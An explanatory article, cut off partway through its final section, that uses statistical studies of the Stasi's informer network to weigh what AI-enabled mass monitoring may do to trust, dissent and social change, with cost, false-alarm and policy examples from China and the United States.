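# What measured effects of historical mass surveillance predict about AI-enabled monitoring

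## How the Stasi watched East Germany, and how its effects are measured

Mass surveillance is the routine watching of all or much of a population, rather than of named suspects. For most of the twentieth century, states relied on officers who opened letters and listened to telephone calls, and on neighbours and colleagues who reported what they had heard. Software can now do much of this work. AI monitoring uses machine-learning systems to collect, read, link and assess records of what people say and do and where they go. It is too new for anyone to have observed how decades of it affect a society. The older kind of surveillance did last for decades, and in a few countries the secret police fell and left their files behind. Since about 2010, economists and political scientists have used such files to estimate how surveillance affected trust, voting, innovation and income.

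One much-studied case of mass surveillance is the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security of the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in eastern Germany from 1949 to 1990. The regime founded the Stasi in February 1950 and enlarged it sharply after strikes and demonstrations spread across the country in June 1953. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, had left by the time the regime built the Berlin Wall in 1961. After that hardly anyone could get out, and even a move to another East German town required a flat from the municipal housing agency. This helps researchers compare lightly and heavily watched places, because East Germans could not easily move between them.

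### Informers and quiet sanctions

The central statistical study of the subject is *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). It reports that in the 1980s the Stasi had around 85,000 regular employees (0.5 percent of the population) and 142,000 informers (0.84 percent).

Informers, whom the Stasi called "unofficial collaborators", were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and workmates at regular meetings with a Stasi officer. Officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the archive that holds the Stasi's files, most informers acted from conviction, fewer for material reward, and fewest because of blackmail. They typically served for six to ten years or longer.

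Much of what informers reported was banal. In one handwritten report from the 1980s, a young informer sorts the youth of Potsdam into New Romantics, punks and their subdivisions, describes their haircuts, trousers and favourite discotheques, and then lists names and addresses. The writer moved in the same circles, and the Stasi used informers because they had this kind of access.

The Stasi also used technical means. It tapped telephones, and by October 1989 it employed 2,192 officers on postal control alone, with machines for opening and resealing letters. But in its own directives, it called informers its main weapon.

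A bad report usually had quiet consequences. A student lost the chance of a university place, or an employee missed a promotion or lost the job. Relatives of known critics regularly got into trouble as well. The Stasi used a method called *Zersetzung*, roughly "decomposition", against people it regarded as organised opponents. It set out the method in 1976 in Directive 1/76, which the Stasi-Mediathek reproduces with a commentary. Officers were to ruin a target's reputation by mixing true, checkable claims with false ones that were believable and impossible to refute. They were also to organise failures at work and in social life until the target lost self-confidence, and to stir up envy and mutual suspicion inside peace, environmental and church groups. A senior officer had to approve each plan. The Stasi used these methods mainly when an arrest would have been inconvenient, often because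 the GDR wanted to protect its international reputation.

East Germans knew the network existed but could rarely tell who belonged to it. The historian Gary Bruce, whom Lichter and colleagues cite, found that the vast majority of citizens had direct contact with the Stasi several times in their lives.

### Why some counties had more informers than others

The GDR was a highly centralised state. In 1952 the regime replaced the federal states with fourteen districts (East Berlin became the fifteenth in 1961). The districts could not make laws and carried out the decisions of the party leadership in Berlin.

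From the mid-1950s, the head of each Stasi district office was fully responsible for securing the territory and could decide how to do it, with authority over the county offices below (209 nationwide). As a result, methods came to differ between districts. Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 percent of the population but around a third of all citizens who were under constant watch. Magdeburg, with 8 percent of the population, accounted for 17 percent of the two million telephone conversations that the Stasi bugged. Cottbus, on the Polish border, had the densest network of informers, and historians do not fully know why. The causes they name include systematic ones, such as important factories or a strong local opposition, and the zeal of the officer in charge.

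Researchers usually measure how heavily the Stasi watched a county by its informer density, the share of its population who were informers. Lichter and colleagues count only operative informers, those who spied, and average their share over the years 1980 to 1988. It ranges from 0.12 percent in the least watched county to 1.03 percent in the most watched, with a mean of 0.38 percent. The national figure of 0.84 percent is higher partly because it includes people who only supplied flats or cover addresses. Differences between districts account for more than a quarter of the variation between counties.

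The standard deviation (SD), a measure of typical spread, is 0.14 percentage points. A county one SD above the mean had 0.52 percent, or about one operative informer for every 190 people, compared with one for every 260 in an average county. In these studies, "one SD more surveillance" means an increase of about this size. Researchers usually put survey outcomes in SDs as well, to compare a trust scale with a voting scale. A fall of 0.1 SD can matter across a whole county, but it is small for any one person. If answers follow a bell curve, it moves somebody from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile.

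### The Stasi beside its sister services

Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* compares the secret police of six communist states in Central and Eastern Europe, all copied from the Soviet service that Lenin founded in 1917 and that later became the KGB. Each regime relied mainly on a single agency for repression at home and espionage abroad, with regional offices organized like its headquarters. In the early 1950s the agencies were also similar in size, ranging from 0.6 officers per thousand citizens in East Germany to 1.4 in Poland, with the Romanian Securitate in between. Their sizes diverged after Stalin's death in 1953. The Stasi grew to about five employees per thousand by the 1980s, which Lichter and colleagues describe as notably high for the Eastern Bloc. The Polish service, the Bezpieka, shrank and then stagnated until 1980.

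Poland's secret police had a thin network of informers by East German standards. *The bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression* (Thomson 2023) estimates that large provinces averaged roughly 800 to 1,100 registered collaborators each in the later 1970s. With 17 such provinces, that implies a national total below 20,000, in a country with about twice the GDR's population. Polish officers also often recruited informers by blackmail or intimidation, which the Stasi seldom did. The Soviet secret police, on which both were modeled, had a far bloodier history and relied on mass arrests and executions in the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938.

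The East German estimates come from an extreme case, with very many informers and comparatively little open violence in the later decades, which is a reason for caution in applying them to Poland or Romania. The same features attract people who want to know how surveillance affects a population when the police rarely need to arrest anyone.

### The files as data

On 4 December 1989 civil-rights activists occupied the Stasi office in Erfurt, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd stormed the headquarters in Berlin. By then the Stasi had destroyed large amounts of material in many places, above all in its foreign espionage branch, according to the Stasi Records Archive. Citizens' committees saved the rest, including the central card indexes needed to find anything in the files. Researchers and journalists gained access in December 1990, according to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains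 of files*, and a law of December 1991 made this access permanent. The archive holds 111 kilometres of documents. Since 1992 more than 1.5 million people have gained access to their own files.

Statistical work relies more on the Stasi's administrative records than on these personal dossiers. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs compiled informer numbers by county in 2008, and Lichter and colleagues added more counties from the archive. They have at least one figure from the 1980s for about 92 percent of counties. Coverage of earlier decades is patchy, so researchers cannot trace the network's growth in as much detail.

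The number of Stasi informers is disputed. The archive's official total for the late 1980s is 189,000, or one for every 89 inhabitants. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in his book *Stasi konkret* that only 109,000 had been active. His objection concerned providers of secret meeting places and "societal collaborators", who were mostly open supporters of the regime. The dispute reached parliament, as a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2013) records.

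The BStU, the agency then in charge of the files, checked samples of both categories. Its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) found that about half of 502 usable files on meeting places involved no recruited civilian, although the Stasi had apparently moved most such files out of its informer total by 1984. Of 144 societal collaborators in the county of Nordhausen, 51 had reported only on work matters and 43 had also reported on people they knew from their free time. The agency saw no reason to exclude either category. It did concede a deeper problem with the statistics, which is that they count files rather than people, and many registered informers were inactive at any given time.

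Lichter and colleagues' measure of informer density excludes both disputed categories, so the disagreement over the national total hardly affects it. The dormant files do inflate it, but if that inflation was spread at random, it would normally make the measured effect of surveillance smaller than the true effect.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

Comparing how much people trust each other in heavily and lightly watched counties can give the wrong answer about the effect of surveillance, as an invented example shows. The example has four counties, two on the coast and two in the hills. A district border runs through both regions, and the Stasi chief on one side is more zealous than the chief on the other. Each additional 0.1 percentage point in the share of informers lowers the share of people who trust strangers by two percentage points.

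| County | Region | District chief | Informers (% of people) | Trust before the Stasi (%) | Trust afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coast | Zealous | 0.6 | 52 | 40 |
| B | Coast | Relaxed | 0.4 | 52 | 44 |
| C | Hills | Zealous | 0.3 | 36 | 30 |
| D | Hills | Relaxed | 0.1 | 36 | 34 |

The surveillance did harm everywhere, but the coast had always been more trusting than the hills, and the Stasi had sent more informers there, perhaps because it had ports and lively churches to watch. A researcher with only the informer numbers and the last column would therefore find more trust where there were more informers, with averages of 0.5 percent informers and 42 percent trust on the coast, and 0.2 percent and 32 percent in the hills.

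Something like this seems to have happened in East Germany. Across all counties, the raw association between informer density and trust in strangers is slightly positive (+0.066 SD), but it becomes negative (−0.098 SD) once Lichter and colleagues apply their full design. They suggest that the Stasi may have placed more informers where civic life was stronger.

**A border design** drops the comparison between coast and hills. It sets A only against B, and C only against D. In both pairs the county with 0.2 points more informers has four points less trust, which is the true effect. Lichter and colleagues pair each county with the neighbour across a district border that shares the longest boundary with it, and estimate

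outcome = α + β × informer density + controls + pair effect + error.

The pair effect removes what two neighbours share, so β, the coefficient of interest, reflects only differences within pairs. The controls include age, industry, the strength of the 1953 uprising and the local vote in 1933.

These estimates assume that the two neighbours would have been alike without the Stasi. There is decent support for this assumption. The regime drew the district borders in a hurry, with last-minute changes. Across the whole country, informer density correlates with most of the background characteristics that Lichter and colleagues examined, but within their border pairs it has no statistically significant correlation with any of them. They also checked whether surveillance in the 1980s predicts voting, religion or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, which it could not have caused, and found that it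 does not. This second check is weaker than it looks, because it has only 102 observations and its standard errors, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, lie between 0.14 and 0.26 SD. It could miss a pre-war difference as large as the trust effect itself.

The share of informers also differed only a little more across district borders than within districts. The average difference was 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts and 0.121 between neighbouring counties in the same district.

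**An instrument** is a source of variation in surveillance that should affect the outcome only through surveillance. It addresses a problem that pairing doesn't solve. Suppose a bitter strike in county B set workmates against each other and also led the local Stasi to recruit more informers. B would then have low trust and many informers, but the informers wouldn't have caused the low trust. Lichter and colleagues use the average informer density in all the *other* counties of the same district as their instrument. In the table, this is 0.1 for B (D's figure) and 0.3 for A (C's figure), and a strike in B affects neither number.

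The calculation first predicts each county's informer density from the rest of its district, then relates trust to that prediction instead of the actual density. In the table, being in the zealous chief's district adds 0.2 percentage points of informers and lowers trust by four points. Dividing four by 0.2 gives the expected loss of 20 points of trust per percentage point of informers.

The second step is reliable only if the first predicts well. Researchers often look for an F-statistic, a test of the first step's strength, of at least 10. The Stasi study's F-statistic is 12 for trust and about 21 at its highest, which is adequate but not comfortable. The study also compares the policies of only fourteen district chiefs, excluding East Berlin's. Lichter and colleagues reran their significance tests using methods designed for so few groups, and every main result held up except the one on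 self-employment.

**A before-and-after comparison** also uses trust levels from before the surveillance, which the other two methods leave out. Trust fell by 12 points in A, eight in B, six in C and two in D, tracking informer density exactly. Because each county is compared with its own past, the old difference between coast and hills does not affect the result. The comparison is valid only if trust would have changed by the same amount in every county without surveillance.

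There are no data on trust in East Germany from before the surveillance. The household survey used to measure trust reached the GDR in June 1990 and asked about trust in strangers only in 2003 and 2008. Economic records go back further, so *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an earlier version of the study, could add a comparison of outcomes such as unemployment and patents that controls for each county's fixed characteristics.

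Thomson's Polish study is a clear example of the method. In 1975 the Polish leadership split most of the country's 17 provinces into smaller ones to weaken regional party bosses. The secret police had to open an office in each new province, and the number of desirable senior posts more than tripled. Before the reform, informer numbers had grown at a very similar rate in the provinces that were later split and the three that were not. Afterwards the numbers diverged. Counted over their original territory, the split provinces averaged 1,132 registered collaborators, against 773 in the others. Thomson attributes the difference to competition. Superiors judged officers partly by how many collaborators they signed up, and officers now had more rivals for promotion. The comparison group of three provinces is small, and the result falls just short of conventional statistical significance when Thomson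 controls for population.

The finding supports the idea that the number of informers in a place can depend on office politics and not on how its people behave, which a border design or an instrument requires. It also means that some informers existed mainly to fill a quota, which Polish headquarters complained about. If zealous district chiefs padded their lists more than relaxed ones did, part of the measured gap in informer density at a border existed only on paper, and no instrument built from district averages will remove it.

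### The bundled treatment

Informers were used alongside arrests, career bans, smear campaigns and one-party rule. Even a perfectly designed study comparing more with less surveillance would therefore measure some of the effects of these other forms of repression along with those of the informers. Researchers call such a combination a bundled treatment, and the problem applies to every study of historical surveillance.

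The Wall, the planned economy and the ruling party were the same throughout the GDR, so a border design, which compares neighbouring counties with different levels of surveillance, cancels out their effects. Because every county in the data had informers, the estimate measures the effect of adding somewhat more of them to an already watched society. It cannot give the effect of going from none to some.

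Other forms of repression varied from district to district, and the study designs are much less able to separate their effects from those of informers. The office that decided how many informers to recruit also decided whose telephone to tap and whose career to spoil. The instrument therefore isolates the effect of a more aggressive Stasi district, not of informers alone. Lichter and colleagues accept this and treat informer density as the best available proxy for the Stasi as a whole. Their results hardly change when they add political arrests per head between 1984 and 1988, or the share of local elites who belonged to the ruling party. Prison or indoctrination is therefore unlikely to drive the findings, although the arrest records mix political and ordinary offences, which they could only partly separate. Neither check covers refused study places, lost promotions or planted rumours, which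 were more common punishments and relied most directly on informers' reports.

AI that reads messages is more like a telephone tap than an informer, so knowing the separate effect of the Stasi's phone taps would help predict the effects of AI monitoring. The Stasi's districts differed in their mix of the two methods. Magdeburg tapped many calls and had relatively fewer informers than Cottbus. But with only fourteen districts, comparing them is unlikely to give a precise estimate of what the taps did on their own.

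The measured effects also include those of opening the Stasi's files after it was dissolved. From 1992, East Germans could read what their acquaintances had reported about them, and by the end of 2021 citizens had filed 3.34 million requests to see records. When the survey asked about trust in strangers in 2003, many respondents had already had a decade to find out who had informed on them.

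## What AI monitoring changes: cost, reach and error

Before an East German could be denied a promotion over a private remark, somebody had to collect the remark, put it on paper, read it, link it to a name, judge whether it mattered and act on that judgement. In 1985 people did all six jobs, with some help from tape recorders, letter-opening machines and card indexes. Software can now do the first three with little human help wherever people talk and write through devices. How well it links records to names varies by country. A great many people still do the judging and acting, even in China, which runs the largest system of AI monitoring.

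### From a remark to a sanction

The Stasi could collect a remark only through an informer in the room, a tap on the line or an officer opening the mail. Much of people's conversation is now in messages that companies store, and their phones reveal their location. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. Learning what was said in a kitchen with no phone nearby still requires an informer or a hidden microphone.

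Transcribing a tapped call took at least as long as the call, because someone had to listen to it. Speech recognition has removed that limit for the major languages. The Chinese company iFlyTek, which began with voice recognition in 1999, now supplies police forces, courts and prisons, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. They also found that China's commercial language models perform poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan because the market for those languages is too small, and that the state is paying laboratories to improve them.

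AI has changed the reading of messages more than any other part of monitoring. Older software searched for listed words, and people evaded it by choosing other words. A language model can follow a paraphrase or summarise a year of somebody's messages. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese censors still use human reviewers for satire, coded speech and sudden shifts in what the party considers sensitive. They base this partly on about 100 job advertisements from 2025, some of which ask for "political acumen". Models have improved a lot since then, so censors probably rely less on human reviewers now.

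Stasi clerks linked reports to people through card indexes. Chinese police can combine facial recognition, phone trackers and biometric databases, and after the protests of late 2022 they traced and visited even people who had covered their faces. Americans can post under a pseudonym, so the government often has to ask a platform who they are. The American Civil Liberties Union says government lawyers have issued dozens of grand jury subpoenas to identify critics of the immigration authorities, according to the Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

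People and machines share the work of judging. In Shanghai, software recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the software must explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The prosecutor still decides, but agreeing with the software takes less work. Chinese police call their tools "digital assistants, not digital deciders", Weber reports, and patrol robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone.

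Software can now carry out some sanctions by itself, such as deleting a post or invalidating a train ticket. Others still take as much work as they did in the GDR. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement and who had asked the chatbot to edit status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) summarises these reports. The methods they describe resemble the Stasi's *Zersetzung*. Officers might make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in his or her home town.

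### The price of reading everything

A rough calculation shows how cheap it has become to read a population's communications. If 16 million people, about the population of the GDR, each spoke and wrote a total of 10,000 words a day, they would produce 160 billion words daily. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English needs about four tokens for every three words, so the daily total would be about 210 billion tokens.

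At 10 cents per million tokens, reading all of it costs about $21,000 a day, or just under $8 million a year. Google listed this price for text input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small models, at its release in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano came out a month later at half the price. Writing a 50-token verdict on every person every day would add only about $320 a day at Google's rate of 40 cents per million output tokens. A stronger model at three dollars per million tokens would cost about $230 million a year.

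The Stasi's payroll is hard to convert into dollars because the East German mark had no free exchange rate, so this estimate uses present-day wages for similar work. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese companies most often offer entry-level content reviewers between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At those wages, the Stasi's 85,000 regular employees would cost between $430 million and $860 million a year, about 55 to 110 times the cost of the cheap model.

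Even this comparison overstates what human readers could do, because they could not have read everything in the example. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words a day. At that rate, the job would take 1.3 million people, about one in twelve of the population, working every day.

The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting and transcribing speech, which accounts for most of the words people produce. In March 2023, OpenAI began charging developers 0.6 cents a minute for its Whisper transcription service. Ten thousand words take a little over an hour to say, so at that rate transcription would cost about $2.3 billion a year, 300 times as much as the reading. OpenAI also lets anyone download Whisper, so a state could run such software on its own computers for much less, but it would still have to pay for microphones and access to phone networks.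 The lower figure is about right for messages that already exist as text on a company's servers.

Reading everyone's communications with AI comes to 49 cents per person per year. The Stasi had to choose whom to watch before it knew what they would say, because each additional target took up an officer's time. At 49 cents, a state can read everything first and then choose whom to watch. It can also monitor every county equally closely. Surveillance would then depend much less on the zeal of the local chief, and the differences between neighbouring counties that economists used to estimate the Stasi's effects would shrink.

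### Rare targets and false alarms

When a state monitors everyone, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones, because most people are not people the state is looking for. The Stasi had this problem on a smaller scale.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a target, for example an organiser of an illegal opposition group. A population of 16 million then includes 1,600 targets. Suppose also that the monitoring system is 99 percent accurate, meaning that it flags 99 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,584 targets and about 160,000 other people, so about 99 of every 100 people it flagged would not be targets.

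In general, if p is the share of targets in the population, s the share of targets that the system catches and f the share of innocent people it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged people who are targets = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is tiny, almost everything depends on f. The table keeps s at 99 percent and lowers only the rate of false alarms.

| False alarms among innocent people | Targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
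|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,584 | 160,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,584 | 16,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,584 | 1,600 | 50% |

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. Running the 161,600 flagged people through another, equally accurate test would leave about 1,570 targets and 1,600 innocent people. But two models trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check is usually a person. If the system reassesses everyone daily and an officer spends an hour on each flag, the state needs about 20,000 officers just to review them, nearly a quarter of the Stasi's regular staff.

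Who is wrongly suspected depends on whether the errors affect the same people each day. If the errors fell at random each day, 97 percent of the innocent population would come under suspicion at least once a year. If the system kept misclassifying the same people, perhaps because of their dialect or sense of humour, 160,000 people would be under permanent suspicion.

In a real case with similar proportions, the US Department of Homeland Security said it had found 16,000 illegal voters in Nevada and later admitted to fewer than 200, the technology blog Techdirt reported in September 2026. Whatever produced the first list, about 99 percent of the people on it were wrongly included.

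False alarms may not be a problem for the state, although the argument so far assumes they are. In Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early versions of a police platform called IJOP wrongly classified some people as high-risk. Ryan and colleagues write that police had orders to follow it anyway. A government that wants to frighten a whole group can tolerate many mistakes within it. The figure of 99 percent also depends on somebody being able to find out later who was a target. This is possible with a forged passport but much harder with disloyalty, where the only test may be the opinion of the officer who reads the flag.

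### What Chinese police and censors use

Censorship is the clearest case of AI monitoring on a national scale. Chinese law makes companies police their own users, and AI systems now scan posts, flag likely violations and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, filters private chats as well as public posts and sells a version of its filters that checks group messages at work. Its system also scores users by risk and punishes repeated violations more heavily. Baidu, the search engine company, sells a platform on which software sorts material into high-risk and ordinary queues and people decide the difficult cases. Their decisions then train the software, which helps automate the reviewers' work. Even so, more than 3,000 staffing firms recruited or supplied censorship workers in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund figures that Ryan and colleagues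 cite.

Police use of language models is newer than their use of facial recognition. Many Chinese cities have a "city brain", a command centre that combines camera feeds, emergency calls and other data. In 2020 Hangzhou's system used facial recognition, which was already common, to match a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its system, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan County, in the western province of Gansu, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles.

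Ryan and colleagues consider these uses to be at a relatively early stage. They also warn that both the officials who buy such systems and the companies that sell them gain from exaggerating what the systems do. The user whom OpenAI banned gives a less polished view, having written for superiors rather than the public. According to the reports, 300 human operators in one province worked on covert influence campaigns, and the province's teams had also experimented with DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese language model called Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition program. OpenAI could not confirm any of this, and people who report to superiors have their own reasons to exaggerate.

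Other projects may never have got past the planning stage. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare travel bookings with police records and flag trips by people the police had classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Another user asked for project plans for a "probe" to scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI found no evidence either way about whether a government agency had used these tools.

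Surveillance that runs itself is further off. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo presented a city-management system in which a central AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, directs other agents. Yichang and Wuyishan are the first cities to try it, and people there still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions. Weber describes a hypothetical scenario in which such a system responds to a protest. It could identify everyone present, bar them from public transport for two days, message their friends to avoid them and assign them daily sessions with an indoctrination chatbot. Officials would step in only when something unusual happened.

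### Pei's case for manpower

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, concludes in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance system relies mainly on labour and organisation. He argues that observers pay too much attention to the cameras. He collected figures for the book from the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions publish.

In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei roughly estimates that China's largest group of informants, the *xinxiyuan* or "information personnel", makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. The police also run their own informants, whom he could not count. The Stasi's informers were 0.84 percent of East Germans, so China has about as many informants relative to its population as the GDR had, despite its technology.

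They do different work, however. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung 2024), Pei says that only about 3 percent of the information from *xinxiyuan* concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and other political targets. The rest is about the public mood and trouble that may be coming. According to one police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10 percent of the police's own informants infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 percent watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the rest report whatever they hear.

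China's professional secret police are much smaller relative to the population than the Stasi was. The main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, but would have 8.4 million at the Stasi's ratio, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). The party needs so few because universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees share the work. Under grid management, a paid attendant patrols each block of about 1,000 residents and reports problems through a phone app.

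Two official watch lists in China hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million names, which is at most 0.9 percent of the population. Local officials and informants check in person where these people are. Around politically sensitive dates, the authorities sometimes assign five people to watch a single target. They could not do this for everyone on the lists, because even at the lower figure it would take more than 36 million watchers, and China has about two million uniformed police. Pei thinks the system could break down if an economic slump doubled the number of people worth watching.

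He also doubts that technology saves money. Cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, data networks break down, and local governments, which pay about 85 percent of domestic security costs, are short of funds. People can defeat some of the equipment by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil, but they can't tell which colleague is an informant.

Pei's numbers are uncertain because he extrapolates from scattered local disclosures, and local offices may inflate their informant totals, as Polish secret police officers did when their promotions depended on recruitment. He also says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works, because the details are secret and most research covers only what the police have bought. So although he shows that China employs an enormous amount of human labour in surveillance, he can't show how much the technology contributes. His book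 also came out before police bureaus began to adopt DeepSeek.

Weber's article is partly a reply to Pei. He agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door and that the technology has so far been mostly passive, but he expects drones, robots and AI agents to take over much of the work that people still do. He and Pei disagree mainly about how long the present situation will last. For the next few years, the most likely result is that reading the messages of an additional million people will cost half a million dollars, while visiting them will require a huge number of staff.

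### Social media screening in the United States

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, bought AI software for monitoring social media from Zignal Labs in 2025, according to Schwenk's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (2025). Later that year, ICE also asked private contractors how they would run a round-the-clock monitoring programme with staff to comb through Facebook and other platforms, according to Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025).

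A later request specifically asked contractors to log criticism of ICE daily and to watch nine platforms in real time. ICE then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). By coincidence, that is close to the yearly cost of reading everything that 16 million people say and write in the example above. Krištopaitytė's *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (2026) reports that two ICE units monitor public posts and that, according to an agency document, users can opt out by not posting.

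Three labour unions made a broader accusation in October 2025, when they sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The latest version of their complaint, published by the digital-rights group EFF (2026), alleges that the government uses automated tools and AI to search the social media of foreigners living lawfully in the United States for opinions it dislikes, with a focus on people at universities. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, the complaint traces the programme to "Catch and Revoke", a March 2025 initiative to cancel the visas of students whom the government considered supporters of Hamas. A "Tiger Team" of analysts built the files on individual speakers. If the allegation is right, machines do the searching and people prepare the case, much as in China.

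No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the suit to go ahead on 1 October 2026, EFF reports. In two related cases, judges were more willing to restrain punishment than data collection. In June 2025 an appeals court threw out a challenge to the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media history, because the film organisations that sued had not shown that winning would repair the harm they complained of, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). In July 2026 a judge suspended a policy of denying visas to people who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking, because he found that it discriminated by viewpoint, Biz Legal Services' *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026) reports.

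### Limits in company contracts

AI companies can also restrict what governments do with their models. The first big public fight over such a limit was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic asked for exceptions covering mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that neither had come up in current operations (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

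On 26 February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and gave Anthropic until the next afternoon to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused hours later. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. By March the designation was in force and Anthropic was fighting it in court.

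If the law already forbids mass surveillance, Anthropic's exception doesn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything it could otherwise lawfully do, though a department might still object to a supplier writing its rules. The computer scientist David Bader gave the opposing view in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). He said that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be impractical, and that AI has made it trivial but the law has not adapted. On this view, much surveillance is lawful mainly because nobody could do it when legislators wrote the rules.

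A contract restrains a government only if it needs the company's model. The banned user's reports to Chinese police superiors described models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier group, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to fix the code for a social media monitoring tool and write its sales pitches. OpenAI closed the accounts, but the tool ran on other companies' models.

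## Three predictions about the social cost of AI monitoring

Even if a state can read everyone's messages for 49 cents a person, it cannot know how people will react. Writers on surveillance have made three broad predictions. On the reach view, harm grows with the number of people and remarks a state can watch, so AI will do more damage than the Stasi did. On the betrayal view, people stop trusting each other because friends and colleagues inform on them, so software will mostly leave that trust intact but still deter people from taking part in politics. On the context view, a dictatorship's secret police are a poor guide to monitoring under law, which may bring enough security to justify its social harm.

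### The reach view

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, and that mass spying will make this worse. He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, from spying, which records what they say. Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap years ago, and he expects AI to do the same for spying. An analyst could ask for everyone who plans to attend a protest, find a person's confidants by checking whom they tell secrets, or search old recordings of people whom nobody suspected at the time.

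AI monitoring may have a social cost even without new cameras or phone taps. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that governments already hold far more data than they can interpret, and that AI can draw strong inferences from very little data. For example, one working paper used AI to guess the personality traits of almost 100,000 business school graduates from their headshots. Such guesses may often be wrong, but a guess about someone's loyalty can be just as frightening when it is wrong.

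Penney and Schneier (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, predict that AI surveillance will hold back social progress by making people censor themselves. They name four causes of self-censorship: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. The effects add up, so a system that combines all four has a stronger effect than any one of them would. They give the example of Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at an intersection, and an electronic billboard showed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

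Penney and Schneier worry most that monitoring will prevent slow changes in morality. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and, to most people, immoral. They became morally acceptable while still illegal, and were legalized later. For that to happen, some people had to break the law for years and let others see how they lived. Nobody can do that if software catches every violation. This loss would not show up in a survey of trust or voter turnout, because nobody can count reforms that never happened.

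Some people predict the same change in behaviour and welcome it. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, said that "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting" (quoted by Penney and Schneier).

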